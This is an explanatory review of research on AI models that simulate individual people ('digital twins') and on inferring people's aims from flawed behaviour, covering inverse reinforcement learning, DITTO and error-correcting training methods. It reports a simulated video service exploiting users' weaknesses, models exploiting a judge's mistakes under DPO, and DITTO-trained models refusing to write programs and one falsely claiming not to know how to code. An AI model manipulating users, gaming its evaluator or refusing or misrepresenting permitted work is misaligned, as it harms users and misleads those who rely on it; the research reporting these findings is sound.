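But about four-fifths of the excess comes from a single game, in which players earn the most by contributing nothing to a shared fund. People contributed 74% of their money, and the best twins contributed 56%. When given no personal information, the model contributed exactly half, which looks more like a habit of splitting evenly than a calculation about earnings. In another game, players earn the most by sending all their money to a partner, and the twins did worse than people, sending 52% instead of 68%.

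### Why twins show some biases and not others

Some of the biases that twins show may come from descriptions of experiments in their training text. People tend to keep a preselected option, which is called the default effect. The mega-study's twins showed this effect strongly in a well-known published experiment, but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues think the training text described the well-known experiment and its result. If so, the twins' answers reflect what psychologists have written about people in general rather than anything about the person in the prompt.

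Twins can even exaggerate a human tendency. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both people and twins. One tested whether people judge harm to be greater when they think someone caused it on purpose. Four of the effects were clear in people, and every kind of twin overstated each one by a factor of about two or more. Across all five experiments, the best twins overstated effects by a median factor of 4.9. About a third of the exaggeration arose because twins vary less than people, which makes any difference between groups look larger. The rest arose because twins reacted more strongly on average.

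The type of question therefore seems to matter. Developers have usually trained the model to give the correct answer when there is one. Binz and colleagues found that post-training reduced models' resemblance to people most in experiments on reasoning and language. Moral and emotional judgments have no correct answer to train for, so a model may give the typical human reaction, more uniformly and strongly than people do. This fits the earlier finding that more advanced models were more rational about probabilities but more human-like about preferences.

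An average bias among twins is not evidence that they inherited it from the people they imitate. If they had, the people with the strongest bias would have the most biased twins. Zhang and Ma found little sign of this. In about half of their 17 tasks, the correlation between twins and the people they imitated was no higher than random answers could produce.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

Short descriptions of a person seem to do very little to help models predict that person's behavior. Binz and colleagues added facts such as age, education and clinical diagnoses to the prompts of several models, and the effect on prediction ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations.

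Describing a person to a model can also produce a caricature. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) gave models personas that were high or low in a personality trait. All the models that followed these descriptions closely put the two groups more than six standard deviations apart, and one put them 13.7 apart. Fine-tuning that model to play characters reduced the gap to 9.6 but also made the personas more alike.

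Fine-tuning works better when the training data contain real people's answers. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on participants' interviews and survey answers, then tested it on other participants.

| Twin | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Qwen, demographic facts, fine-tuned | 62.2% |
| Qwen, interview and survey, prompt only | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, interview and survey, prompt only | 72.8% |
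| Qwen, interview and survey, fine-tuned | 75.2% |
| People, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Fine-tuning also removed most of the exaggeration in the five experiments. But the model was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions and experiments, so the results don't show how it would perform on new questions or experiments. The first row shows that it still needed the interviews and surveys to tell people apart.

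Fine-tuning also did not make the twins' choices in the economic games more individual. The tuned model gave the same answer for nearly everyone. It sent 90% of its money in the trust game and contributed 90% to the shared fund, both more than people did. Another study, *Decoding the Human Factor* (2026), found that fine-tuning a small model on personality tests and people's choices in various scenarios helped it predict individuals' strategic decisions. The small model performed about as well as much stronger models that received the person's traits in a prompt.

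These systems learned from many people at once. Fine-tuning on one person's records is harder because most people leave too few comparable decisions. The chess clones that could identify players from their mistakes needed thousands of games by each player, whereas someone who answers 500 survey questions makes only one decision of each kind.

Records of how someone talks are easier to collect, but they may not show how the person decides. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) tested whether rehearsed conversations predict real ones better when the twins sound more like their owners. Fine-tuning the twins to talk like their owners made the predictions worse. The fine-tuned twins also repeated whole sentences in about 70% of calls, compared with 6% for twins without this training. The real speakers never did this, so the flaw came from the training.

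Park and colleagues' results also suggest that style matters little for predicting answers. When they replaced each interview with a bullet-point summary, which removed the person's way of speaking, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Style can still make a clone convincing to people who don't know the person it imitates well. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an experiment with one volunteer's private messages in which imitations were far more convincing to strangers than to acquaintances.

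Fine-tuning may have a clearer advantage in copying fears. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared a model prompted to act paranoid with a version fine-tuned on examples of paranoid behavior. The prompted model mixed suspicious remarks with reminders that it was an AI and advice to seek professional help. The fine-tuned version gave suspicious interpretations by default, without the disclaimers. When asked whether people were trying to harm it, it described a boss who had stopped speaking to it and friends who spread rumors. The training examples illustrated paranoia in general, so the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning can capture one person's particular fears. But it suggests that a twin made only with a prompt may obscure an anxious person's fears because the model tends to add reassurance.

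### Commercial twins

Companies already sell simulated survey respondents. According to Peng and colleagues, Simile has raised $100 million, and investors have valued another company, Aaru, at about $1 billion. The mega-study used twins built from public data, so it doesn't show how well these companies' products work. Customers would need to compare a product's answers with those of real people, because it is hard to predict intuitively what a twin will do. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mainly academics and managers, to predict the results of five experiments for both people and twins. The experts' average predictions were consistent with the effects on people in all five experiments, but with the effects on twins in only two.

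## Attempts to learn people's aims without their mistakes

Unlike a digital twin, an assistant usually shouldn't repeat a person's mistakes. If someone always misses trains because they underestimate how long packing takes, an assistant planning their next trip should get them to the station on time. To do this, it has to work out what the person was trying to achieve.

### Inferring an aim from behavior

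The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that this method uses demonstrations to recover a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and then trains a policy to maximize that reward.

This requires an assumption about how people's aims lead to their actions. The usual one is that people are noisily rational, so that they choose action a with probability

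e^(β·Q(a)) / Σ_b e^(β·Q(b))

where Q(a) is the total reward they can expect after taking action a, and β measures how reliably they pick the best action. The system then looks for the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable.

Suppose a driver takes the faster of two routes 80% of the time. With β equal to 1, the fitted value of the faster route is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, higher than that of the slower one. A system that pursues the inferred aim will take the faster route every time, and can look for fast routes in cities where the driver has never been. But if the driver takes the slower route 80% of the time because they misjudge the traffic, the system will infer that they prefer it and take it every time.

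### A poker hand with two explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives an example in which one choice fits two opposite aims. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold, only a pair of tens would beat her. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare cards.

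Alice may want money, in which case she has judged the odds correctly and is right to call. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. If she then takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens, she will also call, but that is almost certainly a mistake. A system that played her next hand would try to win under the first explanation and to lose under the second.

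Watching Alice play more hands provides evidence about what she wants, but doesn't settle the question. If she catches sight of Bob's cards and still folds a winning hand, she probably wants him to win. This conclusion assumes that she acts sensibly when she knows the cards. Her behavior also fits an explanation that sounds absurd, which is that she wants money and chooses the worst move whenever she can see what it is.

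### Why simplicity doesn't settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann turn this into a general result. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a "planner", the procedure that turns aims into actions, including all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy,

π = p(R)

Even if an observer knows exactly what a person would do in every possible situation, any reward function is still possible, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behavior.

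Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and find three very simple pairs that fit any behavior:

- The person has no aims, and the planner just lists what they do.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do in each situation, and plans perfectly.
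- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always picks the worst option.

Any pair that fits the behavior contains enough information to work out π, so its description can't be much shorter than a description of π. Each of these three pairs needs only π and a few extra lines of code, so it is close to the minimum length. A sensible account of a person needs more. For example, it might have to specify why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account needs this extra information, but they don't prove it.

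Even if a sensible account of a person's aims were among the simplest, the opposite account would be about as simple. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

The choice of explanation strongly affects whether mistakes carry over. A system that uses the second explanation will do whatever the person would have done, including their mistakes, so inverse reinforcement learning becomes an elaborate form of behavioral cloning. A system that uses the third will avoid doing whatever the person would have done.

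The result applies to a learner that relies only on observed behavior and a preference for short programs. People infer each other's aims all the time and often agree about them, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share further assumptions. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a sensible aim or a mistake.

### Supplying what behavior leaves out

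One option is to tell the system how people err. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted walker who sees at most four steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because a better one is out of view. A system that assumes noisy rationality will infer that the nearby reward must be almost as good. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did much more damage than the irrationality itself. When the system knows the kind, mistakes can even help, because the choices of someone who errs can reveal how much better one option is than another, while a perfect planner takes the better option however small the difference.

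Learning the biases from behavior is harder. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites earlier work that tried to learn them from demonstrations of similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

For chatbots, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting β for each response, so that choices that probably reflect a bias have less influence on the reward model. Earlier methods set one β for a whole scenario, which also reduces the influence of raters who avoided the bias.

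Another option is to collect more evidence from people. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a system that looks for aspects of a task that vary widely between demonstrations. It treats this variation as a sign that the person didn't show clearly what they wanted, and asks for new demonstrations of those aspects. This helps with carelessness and gaps in the data. But a mistake that someone makes the same way every time varies little, so by this measure it looks like a firm preference.

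Corrections can be flawed too. *Q-OIL* (2026) scored the actions people took when they interrupted a robot to correct it, and found that these were further from the best available action than the actions in ordinary demonstrations.

People's improvement over time also gives evidence of what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone whose average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks toward zero as they learn. A very simple rule assumes that such a person wants whatever they did the last time they were in the same situation. Its total shortfall is only slightly larger than the person's own. But no method can reliably recover the full reward function, because someone who settles on the best option may never reveal how they value the others. The guarantee also assumes that mistakes fade with practice, so if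 the driver never discovers the faster route, the rule will copy the slower one.

Developers can also supply normative assumptions directly. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives several examples, including that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, that moral values matter more than tastes, and that people's unconscious prejudices and fears should be removed. Gorman and Armstrong think writing a complete list by hand would be far too complicated. People also disagree about what belongs on it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways.

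Modeling known biases doesn't avoid this problem, since calling something a bias is a normative assumption. If someone refuses a coin toss that would win them $6 or lose them $5, a system will take the bet for them if it treats loss aversion as a mistake, but refuse it if it treats loss aversion as a preference.

### How accurate must a model of human error be?

No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters how much damage a small inaccuracy does. Hong and colleagues represent a person's aims as a list of numbers and measure how far the assumed model of the person's behavior diverges from the real behavior. They prove one discouraging and one encouraging result.

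In the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person's behavior can ruin the inference of their aims. For any set of demonstrations in a task with continuous actions, such as steering, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose aims are so different from the inferred ones that the squared error is more than half the largest possible. However, the proof depends on a contrived person, whose behavior departs from the model at precisely the actions that happen to be in the data.

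The encouraging result is a limit on the average error:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

It holds if the assumed and real behavior are both "strongly log-concave" in θ, where c measures how strongly. Roughly, this means that if raising the value someone places on chocolate has made them prefer it to vanilla, raising that value further never makes them switch back.

With unlimited data, the limit follows from splitting the behavioral cloning penalty into entropy and divergence. The true aims would give a penalty that exceeds the lowest possible one by exactly the divergence, so the inferred aims can lower the penalty by at most that amount. Log-concavity means that aims at a distance d from the inferred ones have a penalty at least c·d²/2 higher, so if the divergence is small, the true aims must be close to the inferred ones.

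The limit is more useful when c is larger. With a divergence of 0.01 and c equal to 1, the typical error is at most about 0.14. If c is 0.01 instead, the limit rises to about 1.4, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The system had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. The ten players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position shrank steadily as the researchers changed the system's assumed model of the player from near-perfect play to a behavioral clone of these players. Results were similar for simulated players with short-sighted planning or a wrong model of their task's physics.

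Each of these tests had only one unknown number. The mathematics also assumes that a single set of aims fits best, so it doesn't address the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. The researchers could tell that their model was improving because they knew where the pad was, but developers who don't know what people want can't check their models this way.

However, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild inaccuracies in the standard models of behavior can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the further danger that a wrong assumption about the options people had to choose from can be catastrophic. Better models of human error are likely to help on average, but a nearly correct model may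 still be unsafe.

### Exploiting people's weaknesses

A system that knows how people err can also use that knowledge against them. Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this with a simulated video service that picks one of 1,000 new videos for a user each day. Five numbers describe what the user enjoys, and five describe which tricks, such as cliffhangers, work on them. Each video has ten matching numbers. The user watches a video to the end with probability

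e^(−d² − t²)

where d is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and t is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. Watching is worth 10 − 100d² to the user, compared with 0 for doing something else, so the tricks bring the user no benefit.

A service that knew both sets of numbers and tried only to get its videos watched succeeded about 77% of the time and left users about 2.4 points worse off. A service that always picked the video closest to the user's tastes got its videos watched about 46% of the time and left users about 3 points better off.

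Gorman and Armstrong also simulated services that started with information about either the user's tastes or the user's weaknesses, but not both. The one given the tastes did the least harm at first, but became more harmful as it learned the user's weaknesses from what they watched. The one given the weaknesses exploited them as much as possible at first, then became less harmful as it learned the user's tastes. Both moved toward the same result as the service that had full information. The researchers conclude that systems should learn people's values directly rather than learn their biases first and work backward.

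The size of the losses depends on the values the researchers chose, including how much users would gain from doing something else. The harm also comes as much from the service's goal as from its knowledge, since a service designed for users' enjoyment would have no reason to exploit their weaknesses. But many real services are designed to attract attention. Gorman and Armstrong cite an experiment in which some clicks came from people struggling to find what they wanted. A system that maximized clicks would have made their search harder.

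### DITTO: treating a few examples as the best answers

Language model developers also use methods related to inverse reinforcement learning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes one in which a reward model learns to distinguish people's demonstrations from the language model's answers, while the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores higher.

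Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, adapted this idea to individual users who provide fewer than ten examples. Their method, DITTO, works as follows:

1. Briefly fine-tune the model on the user's examples.
2. Have the model write several answers of its own to the same prompts.
3. Build pairs of answers in which the user's example always counts as better than the model's, and an answer from a later version of the model counts as better than one from an earlier version.
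4. Train the model on these pairs with DPO, then repeat from step 2.

In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare the user's examples with the current model's answers, 20% compare them with earlier models' answers, and 10% compare answers from two versions of the model. A few examples can therefore produce any number of comparisons without the user rating anything.

The researchers tested DITTO on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 authors, using seven examples from each. GPT-4 compared texts from two methods at a time and judged which sounded more like the author. The researchers also asked 16 people to write four emails each and then choose between emails that different methods had generated for new tasks. The table shows how often each method won.

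| Method | Sounded more like the author | Preferred by users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-4, user's own instructions | not tested | 47% |
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt | 59% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on the examples | 65% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B, DITTO | 77% | 69% |

For one user, DITTO with four examples worked better than 500 ratings of pairs of the model's answers. But DITTO also made some of the models refuse to write programs, and one claimed not to know how to code.

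Shaikh and colleagues say that DITTO can go beyond the demonstrator. They prove that the model will earn more reward than the user's examples if

J − r > α·D(model, best) − α·D(model, start)

Here r is the average reward of the examples, and J is the highest score any model could reach after a penalty, weighted by α, for diverging from the starting model. The two D terms measure how far the trained model diverges from the best model, which is the one that reaches J, and from the starting model. The condition holds if there is room to improve on the examples and training gets close enough to the best model.

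But DITTO's derivation assumes that the user already writes in the way that earns the most reward. If that is true, no model can earn more on average, and the condition can never hold. The model can beat the user only if the user falls short of their own aims. The experiments measured resemblance to an author and users' preferences, but not whether the model avoided anyone's mistakes.

DITTO is unlikely to remove a systematic flaw. Suppose a manager's emails always leave out the deadline, while the model's own emails usually include it. In the 90% of pairs that contain one of the manager's emails, the manager's email counts as better. In the rest, the later model's email counts as better, and that model will probably have begun to leave out deadlines too. Training would teach the model to leave them out. The reward model in the related method has the same weakness, because a consistent mistake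 makes a person's writing easy to distinguish from the model's.

### Letting someone correct the examples

Iterative label refinement drops the assumption that the person's example is always better than the model's. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) fine-tune a model on flawed examples, have it write an alternative to each one, and ask a judge to choose between them. If the judge picks the model's version, that version replaces the original. They then train a new model on the revised examples and repeat the process.

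The tests covered mathematics, database programming and safe instruction following, with small language models standing in for unreliable people. The method outperformed both ordinary fine-tuning and DPO. DPO helped little or not at all when both the examples and the judgments were unreliable. It needed a strong penalty to keep the model from exploiting the judge's mistakes, but that penalty also kept the model from unlearning the mistakes in the examples. The method also outperformed DPO when people wrote and judged the answers under time pressure.

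The simulated judge was built on the same small model as the simulated writer, so the two probably shared some weaknesses. But the judge had learned to judge from correct answers. A judge without that training might keep any mistake it shared with the writer.

The largest reductions in copied errors come from a method for agents that act step by step, described in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (Poole and Lee, 2026). An evaluator watches recorded demonstrations and marks moments as good or bad. Training then adds a penalty to the usual imitation objective. In its basic form, the penalty for each bad mark is ln(10), or about 2.3, times the probability that the model gives to the marked action. In the earlier example, where demonstrators were wrong 20 times in 100, marking every wrong action would lower an ideal copy's error rate to about 14%. Repeated marks in quick succession make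 the penalty stronger.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal by a particular route. People recorded up to 50 good demonstrations and 50 bad ones that circled the goal without reaching it. A person then marked the bad ones. Adding these marks to the strongest existing imitation method reduced the share of steps that broke the rules by up to 92%. On a second route, which the bad demonstrations rarely followed, the share fell by at most 67%.

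The highest figure, 98%, comes from a simulated swimmer with a speed limit. In that test, programs supplied both the demonstrations and the marks, and the marks were based on the same speed violations that the researchers used to score the result. The 92% figure is better evidence of what a human evaluator can achieve, though the people who recorded the bad demonstrations made them bad on purpose. An evaluator may find it much harder to spot a mistake that the demonstrator believes is correct, and won't mark it if they share that belief.
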